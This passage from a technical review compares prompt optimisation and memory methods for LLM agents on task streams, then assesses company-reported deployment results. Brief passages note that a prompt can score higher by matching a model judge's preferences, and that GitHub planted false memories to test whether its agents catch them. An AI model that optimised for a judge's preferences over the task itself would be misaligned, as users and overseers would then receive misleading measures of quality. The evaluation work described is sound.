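|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| GEPA | +5.8 | +0.9 |
| Meta-Harness | +0.8 | +1.9 |

GEPA did much worse on the mixed stream, even though it kept getting feedback on every kind of task. Rules for the different tasks still took space from one another in the prompt. Text about the programmers' community database fell from 37% of the prompt after 50 tasks to 6% after 200, and accuracy on both databases ended below the starting level.

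Mixing tasks changed ReasoningBank's performance little, as in AgentStream. In both studies, the method that puts everything in one text did worse when tasks were mixed. This agreement is encouraging because the studies used different models and different prompt-based methods. AgentStream tested ACE, which adds separate entries rather than rewriting the whole text as GEPA does, so such rewriting can't explain why ACE did worse on mixed tasks.

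Retrieval collision still occurred in the mixed stream. The agent retrieved a lesson from the wrong kind of BFCL request in 38% to 60% of cases.

### How far the results go

Chen and colleagues ran each test task eight times, which makes their scores more reliable than AgentStream's, but some noise remains. Before any learning, the same agent's accuracy on complete requests was 79.2% for one stream and 77.1% for another. A loss of one or two points is therefore weak evidence of interference, while a loss of 13 points is hard to explain by chance.

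Repeated testing also can't measure how much the learning itself varies. GEPA might write a quite different prompt if run again on the same 50 tasks, as ACE did when Pham and colleagues changed the task order. Each stream used only one model and one order of blocks, so it's hard to know how typical any prompt was.

The setting was in some ways harder than real deployments need to be. A company that runs separate agents for bookings and databases already knows which kind of task each request is, so it can keep their prompts and memories apart. ReasoningBank might also do better with a similarity cutoff, or if it retrieved several items to compare, although retrieving more items lowered its score on WebArena's shopping tasks.

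### Separate sections, replay and rejected edits

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, tested several remedies on the same four streams, using the newer Gemini 4. Their method, also called GUARD, combines three ideas:

- It divides the playbook into sections according to the tools and data formats that the agent can see before it starts a task. The agent reads only the matching section.
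- It keeps a sample of earlier tasks with the same tools and tries each edit on them as well as on new tasks. Vassilyev and colleagues' failure replay similarly returned to old tasks.
- It rejects an edit unless the overall gain is larger than the losses on individual tasks. If an edit hurts only a few tasks, the model can try to repair it by adding a condition that limits when the rule applies.

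GUARD works without known answers. Before each task, a model uses the request and the tool descriptions to write a checklist, with items such as whether the agent used valid names and followed every instruction. After the attempt, the system marks each item as passed or failed, partly by running the agent's actions on a copy of the environment. GUARD can then distinguish requirements that the latest edit broke from those the agent has never satisfied.

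The agent scored 69.9% without learning. The table shows average accuracy (%) at the end of the streams, with one text for all tasks and with separate sections.

| Method | One shared text | Separate sections |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Meta-Harness | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| GUARD | 72.4 | 73.2 |

Separate sections helped GUARD slightly and didn't help the other two. The test had only 360 task attempts per method, so GUARD's lead over ordinary GEPA is about three tasks. GUARD also showed no forgetting when it used a single shared text, which suggests that replaying old tasks and rejecting harmful edits did more to prevent forgetting than dividing the text into sections.

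Sections based on tools couldn't have solved the problem with incomplete and complete requests, because both use the same tools. For these requests, GUARD relied on rejecting edits. On the workflow stream, it first learned from incomplete requests. The next edit lowered scores on the old tasks by as much as it raised them on the new ones, so GUARD rejected it. This prevented forgetting, but the agent learned nothing from the second block. It finished with 70.0% accuracy, the same as GEPA.

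GUARD's reported zero forgetting may partly reflect how Zhang, Kang and colleagues ran the tests. They ran each test task once and reused the result whenever the text the agent read was unchanged. GUARD keeps separate sections for different kinds of task, so an edit for one kind can't change the scores on the others. GEPA uses a shared prompt, so every edit changes the text for all tasks, and their scores can vary by chance when they are run again. The study also used the lowest later score to measure forgetting, so an unlucky run would count against GEPA but not against GUARD.

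GEPA's severe forgetting on the workflow stream didn't recur here. Its accuracy on the incomplete requests was 3.3 points higher after the second block, a gain of one task out of 30. The studies used different models and block lengths, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Accuracy on the same tasks dropped by 20 points with RRSI, another method that rewrites the agent's instructions and accepts small losses.

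A separate experiment on business software gives stronger evidence for rejecting edits. Across 236 test tasks in five areas, such as calendars and customer service, the agent scored 65.8% without learning and 66.5% with GUARD. When the researchers removed the rule for rejecting edits, the score fell to 56.1%, so the rule prevented a large loss even though GUARD barely improved on the agent without learning.

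Meta-Harness's own validation check had a similar effect in Chen and colleagues' tests. It rejected at least half of the proposed edits on the topic and workflow streams, which kept stability close to 0 but left little plasticity. When they removed the check, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 on the topic stream and from −0.5 to −5.5 on the workflow stream. But the check used only tasks from the current block, so it couldn't detect edits that hurt earlier tasks.

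The obvious remedy for wrong retrieval is to search by more than the wording of the request. Chen and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it. For example, a booking system could compare the request with the fields that the tool requires, and store lessons about missing details separately from lessons about complete requests. Learned values like MemRL's would probably not be enough. The value of "ask how many people are coming" would rise during a run of incomplete requests and fall during a run of complete ones, but the agent needs to know whether the current request is complete.

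### Tasks that depend on earlier ones

The tasks in all these streams are independent, but in ordinary work a later task often needs a file or a decision from an earlier one. *EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes such links in its streams. In some, the agent learns a rule for grading security evidence, applies it to several cases and later receives a correction. It then has to drop the outdated part of the rule and keep the rest, so some forgetting is necessary.

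They compared three conditions. In the first, the agent started every task with nothing from earlier ones. In the "frozen" condition, it kept its files and history but couldn't run a separate learning step after each task. In the "evolving" condition, it kept its files and history and could also run that step, if it had one.

With GPT-6.1 Terra, keeping files and history raised the scores of all five agent frameworks by 5 to 36 points on tasks about facts and rules. Allowing the learning step raised Prime Agent's score on these tasks by another 23 points but lowered two other frameworks' scores by about 3. On programming, data analysis and similar work, the learning step lowered Prime Agent's score by 0.6 points.

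One group of tasks can also account for an average gain. On programming and data work, OpenAI's Codex scored 3.5 points higher in the evolving condition, but 1.7 points lower when the 50 tasks that use D3, a charting library, were excluded.

Even the larger differences may have little to do with learning. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, one framework scored 7.7 points higher in the evolving condition although it ran no learning step. The researchers also combined runs from several software versions and didn't measure how much results varied between repeated runs, so they treat their comparisons as descriptive.

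## What companies report from deployed systems

Software companies now use both prompt optimisation and retrieval of past experience in products, where code, tools and customers' requests change while the agent is in use. Nearly all the published figures come from the companies themselves. A few companies ran A/B tests, which randomly assign users to versions with and without a change. Others scored a change on internal examples, compared figures before and after a launch, or repeated what a customer had told them.

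### Copilot checks a memory before using it

GitHub's Copilot coding agents share one memory, which the company described in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026). When an agent finds something likely to matter later, it stores a short fact with a reason and citations to the supporting lines of code. In GitHub's example, the reviewing agent sees a developer change a version number in three files at once, and stores the locations and the fact that the three numbers must match. If someone later changes only one, the agent can point out the other two.

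At the start of a session, this version of the system put the project's most recent memories in the prompt. It didn't search for similar tasks, so it resembled a playbook for each project more than ReasoningBank. The prompt tells the agent to read the cited lines before relying on a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, the agent should store a corrected version. If the memory is still accurate and useful, the agent should store it again, which renews its date. According to GitHub's documentation, the system deletes any memory not used for 28 days.

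GitHub considered cleaning the store in the background instead. But a software project usually has several branches, or parallel versions of the code, and a fact can be true in one and false in another. Checking the cited lines in the current branch shows whether the fact is true there. This takes a few file reads, which added no significant delay in GitHub's tests. Facts from abandoned changes can stay in the store because they fail the check unless the current code supports them.

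This helps with drift because the agent doesn't have to fail first. Suppose a booking agent has stored a list of the fields the restaurant tool requires, with a citation to the tool's description. If the description now also requires a phone number, the agent will see that its list is out of date before it submits the form. The check wouldn't prevent the retrieval collisions that Chen and colleagues found between complete and incomplete requests, because lessons about both kinds of request can be true of the same tool.

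GitHub also planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents caught and corrected them in every test case, though GitHub doesn't give the number of cases. These should be the easiest errors to catch. A harder test would be a memory that cites real code but contains a wrong rule inferred from it.

GitHub turned Copilot Memory on by default for individual subscribers in March 2026 (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*). In May, it began letting administrators switch off stored facts for a whole project (*Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI*).

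### A/B tests with users

In GitHub's A/B tests, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. For the reviewing agent, 77% of the feedback on its comments was positive with memory and 75% without. GitHub gives p-values below 0.00001 for both differences but no sample sizes. The tests are the strongest evidence from these companies that memory helps in ordinary use. They don't show that memory beats a good set of fixed instructions, because GitHub compared memory only with no memory.

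*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests of five customer-support agents at Nubank, a bank with over 100 million users. Customer satisfaction, measured by a survey score after each conversation, rose by 4.5 to 40 percentage points. For the agent that handles questions about card deliveries, satisfaction rose by 37 points and the share of customers who didn't need a human rose by 29 points.

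GEPA contributed to this only indirectly, by rewriting the prompts of the model judges that scored test conversations. People wrote the agents' own prompts. The old card-delivery agent could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could also track a delivery and order a new card, which probably explains much of the improvement.

GEPA made the judges more accurate. Agreement with human labels rose from 58.1% to 73.0% for a judge that checked the agent's use of delivery data, and from 68.9% to 88.9% for one that checked how the agent verified customers' input. But the second judge's test set had only about 27 examples, and always giving the more common label would have scored 77.8%, three fewer correct answers than the improved judge.

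Among the versions Nubank deployed, those in which the judges found fewer failures also tended to have more satisfied customers. This gives some support for choosing versions by the judges' scores, although there were only about ten versions and each tended to add features to the last.

### Internal tests of GEPA and memory

Databricks, a data and AI company, tested GEPA on extracting structured records from long business documents and published the results in *Building State-of-the-Art Enterprise Agents 90x Cheaper with Automated Prompt Optimization*. Databricks has an interest in the outcome. It offers GEPA to its customers, as it explains in *MLflow Prompt Optimization (beta)*, and Agrawal and colleagues list three GEPA authors, Krista Opsahl-Ong, Arnav Singhvi and Matei Zaharia, as working there. All three also signed the Databricks post.

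The "90x" is the difference in serving cost between two 2025 models, Claude Opus 4.1 and the cheaper, open gpt-oss-120b. That difference existed before Databricks optimised any prompts. GEPA raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 4.3 points, from about 2 points below Opus to 2.2 points above it. When Databricks also used GEPA on Opus, Opus gained 6.4 points and again scored higher. On this task, a better prompt therefore made a much cheaper model good enough to replace an expensive one whose prompt had not been optimised.

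Databricks compared GEPA with fine-tuning, using GPT-4.1 on part of the same benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the score by 1.9 points, GEPA by 2.1, and the two together by 4.8. GPT-4.1 with GEPA alone cost about 20% less to serve than the fine-tuned model. That estimate used OpenAI's prices for fine-tuned models, so it may not apply to a company that runs its own model. Adding GEPA's prompt to the fine-tuned model raised its serving cost by about 22% because the prompt was longer.

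Two other companies found that GEPA needed restrictions. *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy* (Wang and Meyerzon, 2026) describes how Dropbox moved a judge of search results from OpenAI's o3 to gpt-oss-120b. With GEPA, the new judge's error against human ratings was 45% lower than with the original handwritten prompt. In early experiments, though, the optimiser copied usernames and phrases from the examples into the prompt and sometimes changed the rating scale, so the team added rules against both. The team was more restrictive with the o3 judge already in production, because a full rewrite of its prompt might have changed behaviour that other systems relied on. There, the optimiser could only choose from a list of short instructions based on people's explanations of the judge's errors.

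Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, ran more than 19 experiments with GEPA on a model that checks conversations for errors. *Optimizing GEPA for production* (Wang, 2026) reports that using 500 examples instead of 50 made the prompt 75% longer and lowered performance by 2%, a small difference for a dataset of just over 600 labelled examples. Without a length limit, prompts grew to over 5,000 characters. A limit of 1,500 characters made prompts about a quarter as long and lowered performance by 0.8%. Wang recommends the limit partly to prevent overfitting, but since the score on separate examples fell slightly, there is better evidence that it saves money and time.

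Anthropic tested its memory tool internally on long, multistep searches. The tool lets a model read and write files outside its context, and the model opens them only when it needs them, according to Anthropic's *Memory tool*. *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the memory tool combined with context editing, which removes old tool results, improved performance by 39%. Context editing alone improved it by 29%, so memory accounts for the smaller part of the gain. That part may have come from keeping notes during a long search rather than from learning across tasks.

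### Before-and-after figures and customers' claims

In *How we used DSPy to turn AI evaluations into better responses*, Jumani and Meyerzon (2026) explain that Dropbox also used GEPA on the prompt of a live chat agent. GEPA tried each new prompt on past internal chats, and model judges scored the answers. After the launch, incomplete answers fell by 26% and total token use by 5.4%. They don't describe a randomised test with users. The launch figures also appear to come from the same kind of judge that guided the search, and a prompt can score higher by matching the judge's preferences.

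Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, writes rules for itself based on developers' reactions and replies. It tests each candidate rule on new code changes and can later disable rules that get bad reactions. Zhao, in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, reports that developers fixed 52% of the bugs it flagged in July 2025 and about 78% by the time of the announcement. But Zhao attributes the improvement up to then to offline experiments by Cursor's staff, so it isn't evidence that the learned rules work.

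OpenAI and Thrive Holdings built an agent that prepares tax returns and uses accountants' corrections to improve its code. Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues (2026) report in *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* that a quarter of returns had at least 75% of their fields correct at launch, and 86% did within six weeks. The returns became harder over the season, so the real improvement may be larger. However, engineers were also adding features and there was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the corrections.

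Anthropic has published results from two companies without giving the number of tasks or describing the comparison. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes Rakuten, a Japanese company, as reporting 97% fewer first-pass errors with memory, at 27% lower cost. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", which reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory between them, and reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company. Dreaming is a form of consolidation, which damaged memories in several of Zhang, Lin and colleagues' experiments. Developers can choose to review the changes dreaming makes before they take effect.

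OpenAI's internal data agent offers to save a lesson when an employee corrects it. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) reports that the agent answered one question in 1 minute 22 seconds with memory, because its memory identified which tables to use. Without memory, the agent was still working on the same question after 22 minutes.

### Comparing running costs

A developer pays for an optimised prompt in advance, and the prompt then adds the same text to every model call. Memory needs little spending in advance, but each task involves a search, a varying amount of retrieved text and usually another model call to write new lessons. The following example uses assumed figures:

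- The model costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and each task takes ten calls.
- Optimisation costs $50 and adds 1,500 tokens to each call.
- Memory adds an average of 500 tokens to each call, and the search costs $0.001 per task. After each task, a model reads 12,000 tokens and writes 400 to update the store.

The optimised prompt adds 15,000 input tokens per task, which cost $0.015. Memory adds $0.020 per task: $0.005 for the retrieved text, $0.001 for the search and $0.014 for writing to memory. The table shows these added costs.

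| Number of tasks | Optimised prompt | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $65 | $20 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $200 |
| 100,000 | $1,550 | $2,000 |

Memory is cheaper below 10,000 tasks and the prompt is cheaper above that. If the tasks change so often that the developer has to optimise again every 5,000 tasks, memory stays cheaper, at $100 per 5,000 tasks compared with $125 for the prompt. Discounts for repeated text would favour the prompt, because it stays the same from task to task. Databricks found a similar pattern for optimisation costs, which made up a large share of the total at 1,000 requests and a negligible share at 10 million.

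Either method can also save money by shortening the work. Dropbox's new prompt reduced total token use. In an example from Amazon Web Services' *Performance benefits*, an agent used about 70,000 tokens and three tool calls per request without memory, and 6,300 tokens and no tool calls with it. The agent could take the information from memory instead of looking it up again, so a request for new information wouldn't bring the same saving. The agent also has to be able to trust the stored answer, and checking it as Copilot does would use up some of the saving.

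### Missing comparisons

None of these companies compared memory with prompt optimisation in the same product, and their measures differ too much to allow comparison across products. GitHub reports 77% positive feedback for Copilot's code review with memory. Cursor, which sells a competing product, calculated that developers had resolved 46.7% of the problems Copilot raised in public projects. Both figures could be right, because developers can react positively to a review without fixing every problem it raises.

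Companies also combine several changes in one release. In *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, GitHub reports an 8.1% increase in positive feedback after a redesign that let Copilot explore a project and remember earlier reviews. GitHub doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the other changes.

Companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, since one that tried GEPA and kept its old prompt has little reason to write about it. GEPA's *Showcase* invites users to send in their success stories. One entry credits GEPA with Databricks' 90-fold cost reduction, although most of that reduction came from switching models.

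Few of the reports describe testing whether an update made the agent worse at something it could already do. An A/B test can miss this, because a gain on common requests can hide a loss on rare ones. The two OpenAI projects are exceptions. During development, the data agent's developers continuously test it on a set of questions with known answers. The tax agent's developers test existing features before an engineer reviews each change. Neither team reports how many changes failed these tests, so it isn't clear how often learning from use would have made the agents worse without the tests.
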